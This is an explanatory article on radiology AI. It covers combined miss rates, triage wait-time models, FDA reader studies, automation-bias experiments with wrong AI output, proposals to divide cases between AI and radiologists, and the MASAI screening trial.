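Suppose half of all cancers are easy to detect and half are difficult. The software misses 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the difficult ones, while the reader misses 5% and 45%. Their average miss rates are still 15% and 25%, but both now miss the same 5.75% of cancers, compared with 3.75% if their misses were independent. The extra two percentage points are the covariance of their miss rates, which Strigini and colleagues add to the product of the two averages. If the software instead missed 25% of the easy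 cancers and 5% of the difficult ones, its average would be the same, but the software and the reader would both miss only 1.75% of cancers. A developer might therefore do better to make the software good at detecting the cancers radiologists find difficult, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate overall.

Strigini and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical screening programme in which 90% of cancers were easy to detect and 10% were difficult. The software failed on 7% of easy cases and 41% of difficult ones. On easy cases, readers missed 14% of cancers when the software had marked them correctly and 18% when it had not. On difficult cases, they missed 40% and 90% respectively. Overall, readers missed 18.9% of cancers.

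- Cutting the software's failures on easy cases tenfold lowered that figure to 18.7%.
- Cutting its failures on difficult cases tenfold lowered it to 17.1%, although only one cancer in ten was difficult.
- On the same numbers, software that never failed would still leave 16.6% undetected, because readers sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

Shared errors also make b hard to interpret. If a reader finds few of the lesions that the software missed, she may have stopped searching, or those lesions may be hard for anyone to see. Training might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the same readers perform on the same scans without the software.

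A reader can keep her errors separate from the software's by reading the images before she sees its marks. Detection then fails only if both miss the lesion, though she still has to judge correctly what either of them finds. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to this order unless something in the workplace made them, since they might depart from it without realizing. They therefore preferred a model that lets the software influence every part of the reading. The experiments on how radiologists respond to AI output measure that influence.

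### Triage as a queue

Triage software mainly affects waiting time. In a simple model, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Reading times average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. The radiologist is busy 80% of the time and finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one. The software flags 10% of scans.

Without triage, the average wait is 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 40 minutes. With triage, a flagged scan mainly waits for the reading in progress. There is an 80% chance of one, and with exponential reading times it will last another 10 minutes on average, however long it has already taken, so the average wait for it is 0.8 × 10, or 8 minutes. Flagged scans take up 8% of the radiologist's time, and waiting for those already in the queue raises the average to 8 / (1 − 0.08), or 8.7 minutes. Unflagged scans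 wait an average of 8 / (0.92 × 0.2), or 43.5 minutes. The average over all scans is still 40 minutes, because the radiologist does the same reading in a different order.

The time triage saves depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. If she is busy 30% of the time, scans wait only 4.3 minutes without triage, and triage cuts the wait for a flagged scan by about 1.2 minutes.

In the busy department, a patient whose disease the software misses waits 3.5 minutes longer than they would without the software. If the software flags 85% of patients with the disease, the average wait for all patients with the disease is about 14 minutes.

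#### The FDA's own models

FDA scientists have built more detailed versions of this queue. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) assumed that the radiologist interrupts her current scan whenever a flagged one arrives. They also assumed that each reading takes 10 minutes, that the disease is present in 10% of scans, and that the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity close to 90%. With one radiologist busy 80% of the time, the software shortened the wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes on average. In a quiet department it saved them only a few minutes, and a second radiologist reduced the benefit further.

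Published stroke data suggest that treating patients 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of them less disabled. Thompson and colleagues extrapolated linearly from this to estimate that saving 40 minutes would leave roughly 11% less disabled. Their estimate holds only if every minute saved in the reading queue also makes treatment a minute earlier.

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tested the model on CT scans for blood clots in the lungs at the University of Chicago. They predicted that triage would save 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. The hospital's records showed savings of 22.2 and 2.8 minutes, the second indistinguishable from zero. The study's inputs imply that three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% at other times, which explains most of the difference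 in savings between the two periods.

The agreement is limited evidence for the model because the data did not show how many radiologists were available at a given moment. The department usually had three or four. The published prediction is based on three, and with four the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. The confidence interval around the measured saving was also wide, from about 6 to 39 minutes. Still, the model gives a plausible reason why hospitals with similar triage software report different results.

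AI triage makes patients wait longer if no program looks for their condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) simulated a department with two triage programs, one for blocked brain arteries and one for subdural bleeding, which collects beneath the skull. No program flagged subarachnoid bleeding, which occurs around the brain's surface. Patients with either of the two targeted conditions waited less, while those with subarachnoid bleeding waited considerably longer, although their condition ranked as more urgent in the model than subdural bleeding. A less specific program for subdural bleeding shortened their wait because it flagged some of their scans by mistake.

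In a simpler simulation with only the artery program and a radiologist busy 80% of the time, a moderate false-alarm rate delayed patients with subdural bleeding by less than 15 minutes, and higher rates increased the delay to about 50 minutes. These figures assume 30-minute readings and a single radiologist, conditions that maximize both time savings and delays. No hospital has yet confirmed the model that covers several diseases. The FDA added the simulation software to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in May 2026 so that manufacturers and hospitals can estimate delays as well as savings.

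### Where full review leaves room to save labour

Total reading time is the number of scans multiplied by the number of radiologists who read each one and by the time each reading takes. Triage changes none of these. If a radiologist must read every scan in full, only faster reading or fewer readers per scan can save labour.

In a busy department, small changes in reading time have large effects on waits. If the average reading in the triage example fell from 10 minutes to 9, the radiologist would be busy 72% of the time and the average wait would fall from 40 minutes to 23 for all patients, without any triage. If checking the software's output added a minute instead, the average wait would rise to 81 minutes. So if dismissing the software's marks takes even slightly more time than the marks save, it can lengthen waits by more than triage shortens them.

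The source of the saved minute also matters. Software that measures a nodule or fills in part of the report can save time without shortening the radiologist's search. But if she reads faster by looking less carefully at unflagged scans, she lowers b. In the first example, a fall in b from 55% to 25% lowered sensitivity by 4.5 percentage points. The label's instruction to review the full images is meant to prevent this, so a radiologist who follows it gives up some of the time the software could have saved.

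The other saving comes from dropping one radiologist, which is possible only where two read each exam. This halves the number of readings, not counting those needed to arbitrate disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist.

Taking scans off the radiologist's list would save more time than either. If software handled 30% of the scans without a radiologist, the radiologist in the triage example would be busy 56% of the time, and the remaining scans would wait about 13 minutes on average. Under the FDA's current definitions, neither triage software nor software that marks or scores findings may handle scans this way.

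### Dividing the cases between AI and radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, proposed such a division in an editorial in *Radiology* in July 2025. They argued that AI assistance had not reliably improved diagnosis because radiologists ignore good advice and accept bad advice. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar described radiologists as "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". In the formula, a and b are both lower than they should be, and their remedy is to stop depending on a and b for every scan.

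The editorial describes three arrangements. In the first, AI gathers the patient's history from the records and a radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist reads the scan first, so AI can't influence her search, and AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up. A radiologist still reads every scan in both. Only the third, case allocation, leaves some scans without a radiologist's reading. AI handles those alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, reports that Rajpurkar and Topol preferred case allocation and saw several ways to do it, such as letting AI rule out normal scans or assigning readers according to the patient's risk.

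Suppose 80 of 10,000 mammograms show a cancer, and radiologists reading all of them would find 60. Software then clears the 5,000 least suspicious mammograms alone, including two that show a cancer. Radiologists read the other 5,000, which contain the remaining 78 cancers. At their old sensitivity of 75%, they would find 58 or 59, one or two fewer than if they had read everything. If their sensitivity rose to 77%, because they had more time or because cancers were more common among the scans they read, they would find 60 again. The case for allocating scans this way therefore depends on two things that can be measured: how many cancers are among the cleared scans, and how much radiologists' sensitivity changes on the rest.

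The best theoretical support comes from an economics paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). It found that the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent uncertain ones to people, who also saw the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added negligible benefit beyond the automation. But the paper tested this on online fact-checking. In breast screening, fewer than 1% of cases are positive and a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, so the AI would have to be much more certain before clearing a case alone.

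#### Objections to the division

One objection is that allocation removes the safeguard from the scans where a miss is hardest to notice. If the software wrongly clears a scan with high confidence, no radiologist reads it, and the error stays hidden until the patient develops symptoms or has another scan. Under full review, the radiologist has a chance b of finding it. That chance isn't zero, though it may be small because the lesion is probably hard to see.

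Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at Penn Medicine, objected to the technology itself in a debate at the RSNA's December 2025 meeting. He called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future" because AI lacked the reasoning and context that complex cases require. He preferred to have AI draft reports and retrieve earlier images for a radiologist. He was judging the models of late 2025 on reading every chest X-ray, which is much harder than clearing only the plainly normal ones. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, replied that most chest X-rays now only check on treatment, such as the position of a tube. Klenske reports that Jha asked what the point of AI was if a radiologist had to check every film. His question has some force, since AI that only reorders the queue saves the department no work.

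David Autor and James Manyika draw the opposite lesson from the disappointing results of assistance. Their article in The Atlantic, *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), cites radiology as an example of "automation overreach" and argues for AI that can collaborate with doctors. If they are right, better design could raise a and b, and hospitals would be wrong to give up on shared reading because of tools that were never built for it. Rajpurkar and Topol don't claim that their alternative is proven. They call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patient outcomes, and say that neither full integration nor complete automation is the best choice on current evidence. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a2z Radiology AI (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

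In a 2020 letter, American radiologists' societies asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI until supervised products were in wider use and had a documented record of safety (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). Such a record would show how the software fails in practice, but not, by itself, how well it would perform alone. An assisted sensitivity of 89% could come from software that finds 85% of the disease, used by the careful reader in the first example, or from software that finds 70%, used by a reader who accepts 98% of its correct flags and finds 68% of what it missed. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to record the software's output separately from the radiologist's decision and later establish which patients had the disease.

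## Reading experiments on how radiologists respond to AI output

Reading experiments can measure how often radiologists accept the software's correct output and how often they catch its errors. Companies run reader studies to obtain clearance, and academic groups have run their own experiments to see what radiologists do when the software is wrong.

### A reader study for clearance

The FDA cleared RevealAI-Lung, a CADx program for lung nodules, on 30 January 2026. Lung nodules are small spots on a CT scan that are sometimes early cancers. The radiologist finds a nodule and clicks on it, and the software scores its relative risk of cancer between 0 and 1. According to the FDA documents that Innolitics reproduces, the maker, RevealDx, tested the program with ten radiologists and the scans of 108 patients.

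Half of the patients had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary practice, which researchers call an enriched set of cases. RevealDx also paired each malignant nodule with a benign one of about the same size. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the score and once without, in random order and 28 days apart, and each time estimated how likely the nodule was to be cancer. The 28-day gap, called a washout period, gives readers time to forget the case.

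The main measure was the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign nodule. The average rose from 0.538 without the software to 0.719 with it, and all ten radiologists improved. If they had followed up every nodule they thought at least 5% likely to be cancer, the software would have raised their sensitivity from 68% to 82% and their specificity from 34% to 47%. Among the 54 cancers and 54 benign nodules, they would have found seven or eight more cancers and raised six or seven fewer false alarms.

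Without the software, the radiologists did little better than chance. The pairing had removed size, one of the main clues to whether a nodule is dangerous. The predicate, made by Optellum, had raised its readers' figure from 0.819 to 0.888. Optellum's readers started much higher and gained less than half as much, but that study used different cases, so the smaller gain doesn't show that Optellum's product is worse. RevealDx warns that its sensitivity and specificity figures depend on the sample and do not describe a population.

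#### What the design leaves out

Companies enrich their case sets because cancers are rare in screening. At a detection rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist would need to read 12,500 mammograms to see 75 detectable cancers. But enrichment makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they are in practice, where a smaller share of images show disease. In 2023 the FDA cleared an Overjet program that marks dark areas around the roots of teeth, often a sign of infection. In the reader study, which Innolitics also reproduces, 19 dentists read 379 X-rays, half of which showed such an area. The software raised their sensitivity by 13.6 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 7.1 points.

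That meant each dentist found about 26 more lesions and raised 13 more false alarms. If only 5% of X-rays showed a lesion, a dentist reading 1,000 X-rays would find about 7 more lesions and raise 67 more false alarms. The area under the curve, which rose by 0.048, is the same in both settings because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

Enrichment may also change how people read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call a scan abnormal when their list contains more cancers than usual. Participants in a reader study also have no queue of waiting patients, and nobody is harmed or sued if they make a mistake.

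The design can also produce a convincing average result with very little evidence about how readers handle cancers that the software misses, which matters a great deal for required review. If a study includes 75 cancers and the software finds 90% of them, the software misses only seven or eight.

### Radiologists given AI probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether radiologists use good AI advice well. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The AI was CheXpert, an academic program trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It gave a probability for each possible finding but did not mark the image.

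Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They used a slider to rate how likely each finding was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York supplied the reference answers. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with these experts.

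The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI and the radiologist would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average did not make them more accurate. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, in contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

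The average effect of zero combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one. It also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people update a belief. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

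log-odds with AI = w × (evidence from the AI) + v × (own log-odds)

A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would set both weights to 1 and, from the AI's output, count only the evidence that her own reading did not already contain. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting of the AI "automation neglect". It is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it.

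The AI sometimes did harm because the radiologists made a second mistake, the correlation neglect that theoretical models had assumed. They treated the AI's output as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction.

Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a hazy patch, decides it is probably a harmless overlap of normal structures, and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI gives 40%. With the estimated weights, she moves to about 16%. But if the AI based its estimate on the same patch, which she has already discounted, its output adds no information and she should have stayed at 10%. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20%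 and 60%, whereas correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The model predicts a clear benefit from the AI in a quarter of the readings. In those readings, the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In the rest, the AI increased the error by three or four points, which almost exactly cancels the gain.

These results support dividing cases between AI and radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would give most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to read only about half of the cases. However, the researchers considered one finding at a time, and a real chest X-ray has to be checked for many. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger program that marked its findings might have helped more. It would not necessarily correct the two mistakes,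 because the radiologists made them, not the software.

### Who benefits from assistance

The average effects of AI were also mixed in other experiments. Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA reported in 2025 that accuracy was higher with AI and that, according to eye-tracking data, the radiologists spent more time looking at the areas that contained tumours. But there was no evidence of a change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, pooled studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography and found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists.

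A hospital might hope to get more from AI by giving it to the radiologists it helps most. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to identify them among 140 of the participants in the chest X-ray experiment, measuring each radiologist's error on a scale from 0 to 100. Across 15 findings, the effect of AI ranged from reducing a radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3 points, while errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. On whether the X-ray was abnormal, the range was wider, from 5.6 points less error to 8.9 points more.

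Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, familiarity with AI and skill did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. The finding on skill contradicts the common belief that AI helps weak readers most. Yu and colleagues showed that a statistical error can produce this belief. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will usually do better the next time she reads them, with or without AI, so AI will appear to have helped her. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, skill no longer predicted benefit.

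How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may better predict how much they gain from AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among those who judged it well. Radiologists also respond differently to AI in hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that some rejected half of the lung clots an AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

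The size of the AI's error had a much clearer effect than any characteristic of the radiologist. On average, radiologists improved by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the right answer, but got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Such large errors were rare (371 readings, against more than 176,000 with small errors), but the radiologists were evidently not good at recognising them.

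### What happens when the software is wrong

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment with mammography software that predates today's AI. In that experiment, 46% of readers without the software recognised cancers that it had missed, compared with 21% of readers using it. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill could explain some of the gap.

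The best-known modern experiment is by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, from 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

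Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. These large drops don't measure the harm from wrong advice alone. The radiologists did no reading without AI, so each drop combines the help from a correct suggestion with the damage from an incorrect one. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman.

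#### Wrong results on chest X-rays

Bernstein and colleagues did include a reading without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, an experimenter read out results that the radiologists believed came from real AI programs. The researchers had made 12 of the 90 results wrong, including four that labeled a cancer case as normal. They later excluded one radiologist who had figured out the deception.

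Without AI, the remaining five radiologists missed 2.7% of those four cancers. When the supposed AI called the same X-rays normal, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result. For eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal, the rate of unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

The experiment shows that wrong AI output can overturn a correct reading, because the same radiologists had judged the same cancers correctly before. It gives only a rough idea of how often this happens, since five radiologists reading four cancers gave only 20 readings per session. The radiologists also did better with AI on the 78 X-rays where its results were correct.

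#### Missed cancers on mammograms

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial AI program, Lunit, and mistakes it had actually made. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's prompts while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that Lunit had missed and 14 mammograms of healthy women that it had wrongly marked.

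When Lunit missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. The unaided figure shows that many of these cancers were visible, which helps to settle whether readers fail on the software's misses because the cancers are hard to see or because they stop searching. The readers' eyes also paused less often on these images with the software, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That difference is small, but it points towards a less thorough search.

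False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the chest X-ray experiment. Specificity on the 14 wrongly marked mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which Lunit had placed marks with suspicion scores of 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a place for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. The program showed every mark with a score of at least 10%, so a low score may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them. A flat verdict of "abnormal", like the one in the chest X-ray experiment, can't reassure readers in this way.

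The marks also slowed reading, from a median of 25 seconds for mammograms with none to 34 seconds for those with four or more. This makes it harder to reduce missed cancers by having the software mark more places.

Taib and colleagues call their work a pilot. All the readers read without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second round. Lunit was wrong on nearly half of the cases chosen for the study, far more often than in screening. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of AI. Readers who had used it for years might have learned when to distrust it or come to rely on it more.

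#### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to protect readers better against the AI's false marks than against its missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans. For scans that the AI wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers gave a completely normal rating 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it.

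An expert can look at an artery the AI has marked and recognise it as a normal variant. When the AI misses a tumour, it leaves no mark to examine, and experienced screeners in Britain overlooked many of these tumours. Each group in the aneurysm study had only three readers, so the contrast needs confirmation.

This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that experience does not predict which radiologists benefit from AI. They measured the net effect of correct and incorrect AI output, and an experienced radiologist who resists bad advice may also resist good advice.

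### Remedies

Several groups have tried to change how the software presents its output, with partial success.

- **Showing confidence.** CheXpert's probabilities told radiologists how sure it was, and they still became less accurate when it was unsure. Gommers proposes a more selective approach, in which the software appears only when it is likely to help (RSNA quotes the suggestion), but the experiment did not test it.
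- **Marking the place.** In the chest X-ray experiment, a box around the suspicious area on abnormal results cut missed cancers on the AI's false negatives from 33.0% to 20.7%. The missed cancers themselves had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes elsewhere saved effort, which left more attention for the other images. The session with boxes always came last, however, so practice may explain some of the improvement.
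- **Explaining the output.** Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps that coloured the areas behind its result. Where the researchers had made the output wrong, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* gives a rate of automation bias of 36.1% without heatmaps and about 17% with them. The least experienced gained most, falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Here too the remedy came last.
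- **Reading first.** In one part of the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same patients with it. The estimates of the two reasoning mistakes come from this group and another that also read each patient both ways. Having already recorded an opinion did not teach them to combine it correctly with the AI's.

Despite the last result, reading the images before seeing the AI output still protects the first search, and a hospital could require a radiologist to justify dropping anything she found in it. But it cannot guarantee a sound second decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not the category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the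 AI more than their first judgement. Their confidence could therefore rise even though they had found nothing new on the image.

Training and financial incentives have not solved the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues showed participants 50 examples of the AI's output and required them to pass a comprehension test. They also offered some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy, which had no significant effect. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that it would help if radiologists felt accountable for their own decisions, but this was not a study finding.

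### AI-drafted reports

These experiments tested marks, scores and short verdicts. Draft reports may affect readers differently. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that generative AI increases automation bias, because fluent, confident prose can suggest more certainty than the analysis supports. None of the studies it identified tested this directly.

The mammography results give some reason for concern about draft reports. A tumour that a draft omits is like one that Lunit left unmarked, and the draft may even state that the area is normal. But radiologists might look more carefully when they have statements to check than when they see an image without marks. To find out, researchers would have to plant omissions and false statements in drafts and have the same radiologists also report the same scans without the drafts.

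### What jurors think of a radiologist who disagrees

Radiologists also have a legal reason to agree with the software. Bernstein and other researchers at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case, one without AI and four with different information about the AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

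The percentages appear in a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells imaging AI. For a missed brain bleed, 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had found it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for overruling it on the brain bleed fell to 48.8%.

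In a second experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors considered another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, and in the other, the radiologist read it twice. Jurors sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had read the scan only once. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. AJMC notes that the experiment did not test whether reading twice also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

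Participants in such experiments judge a short description, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. But simply believing that jurors think this way can affect how radiologists work. A radiologist who overrules a flag can be blamed if she is wrong. If she accepts a false flag, she usually faces no consequences, but the patient gets an extra scan. There was some sign of this caution in the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists ordered unnecessary follow-up for 86.0% of the wrongly flagged patients when they thought the AI's result would stay in the record, and for 80.5% when they thought it would be deleted.

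The incentive helps patients much less when the software misses their disease. If the radiologist and the software both overlook a tumour, jurors are more lenient toward the radiologist than if the software had found it. Legal pressure is therefore weakest for cancers the software misses, and the British screeners did worse on these cancers with AI than without it.

### How many errors review catches

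The table gives the results, converted to a common measure, the share of readings in which the radiologist gave the right answer even though the software was wrong.

| Experiment | The software's error | Right without AI | Right despite the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | Cancer called normal | 97% | 67–79% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | Healthy patient called abnormal | 49% | 14–20% |
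| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Cancer left unmarked | 71% | 39% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | Healthy woman marked | 21% | 39% |
| Aneurysm study, brain scans | Normal artery flagged | 62% | 44% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Wrong category suggested | Not measured | 20–46% |

In these experiments, radiologists caught some of the software's errors but missed many, including errors they would not have made on their own. No single catch rate applies to radiologists in general, because the researchers chose which errors to show. Radiologists might catch more errors in practice, where they often have earlier images, the patient's history and, in Europe, a second reader. They might also catch fewer, because real errors are rarer and it is hard to stay vigilant when the software is nearly always right.

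Even weak review can increase the share of cancers found. In the earlier example, the software finds 85% of cancers and the radiologist accepts 95% of its correct flags. If she also finds 39% of the cancers the software missed, as the British readers did, together they find 86.6% of all cancers. If she searched as well as she does without AI and found 71% of the missed cancers, together they would find 91.4%.

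A clearance study would not show that loss of almost five points. If the same radiologist, working unaided, found 80% of the cancers the software flags and 71% of those it misses, she would find about 79% overall. The study would compare that with 86.6% and report an improvement of about eight points.

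## Randomised trials of AI under radiologist review

A randomised trial, unlike a reading experiment, assigns real patients by chance to care with or without the AI, so the groups should differ in little else. The most complete such trial in imaging is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which ran within Sweden's national screening programme. It assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported reading or the usual double reading without AI.

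### How MASAI used the software

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports on the first 80,000 women. The hospital's image archive randomised each examination automatically after the radiographer had taken the images. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara then gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

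The radiologists could see the score in their worklist and on the image screen from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. The 1% of examinations with the highest risk carried an extra flag, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together.

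The software could not recall or clear anyone. If it failed to process an examination, which happened 342 times in the full trial, the woman got standard double reading.

Lång and colleagues let the AI influence the radiologists because they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Most of the experiments on automation bias treat this kind of influence as a fault.

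### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers, which took longer to count because the researchers had to follow every woman for at least two years. The table combines the two reports. The false alarms are the recalls minus the cancers found at screening, and the numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

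| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
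| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They made 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The trial did not measure reading time, but Lång and colleagues estimated that the readings saved among the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months at 50 examinations an hour.

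Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the milk ducts or lobules where they began. Detecting more in situ cancers is a concern because some would never have caused symptoms. But about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, which makes them more likely to progress, and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

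#### What happened to interval cancers

MASAI mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers than double reading. Because the AI saved so much work, the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading passed the test, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

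The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These comparisons are descriptive, and differences of this size could be due to chance.

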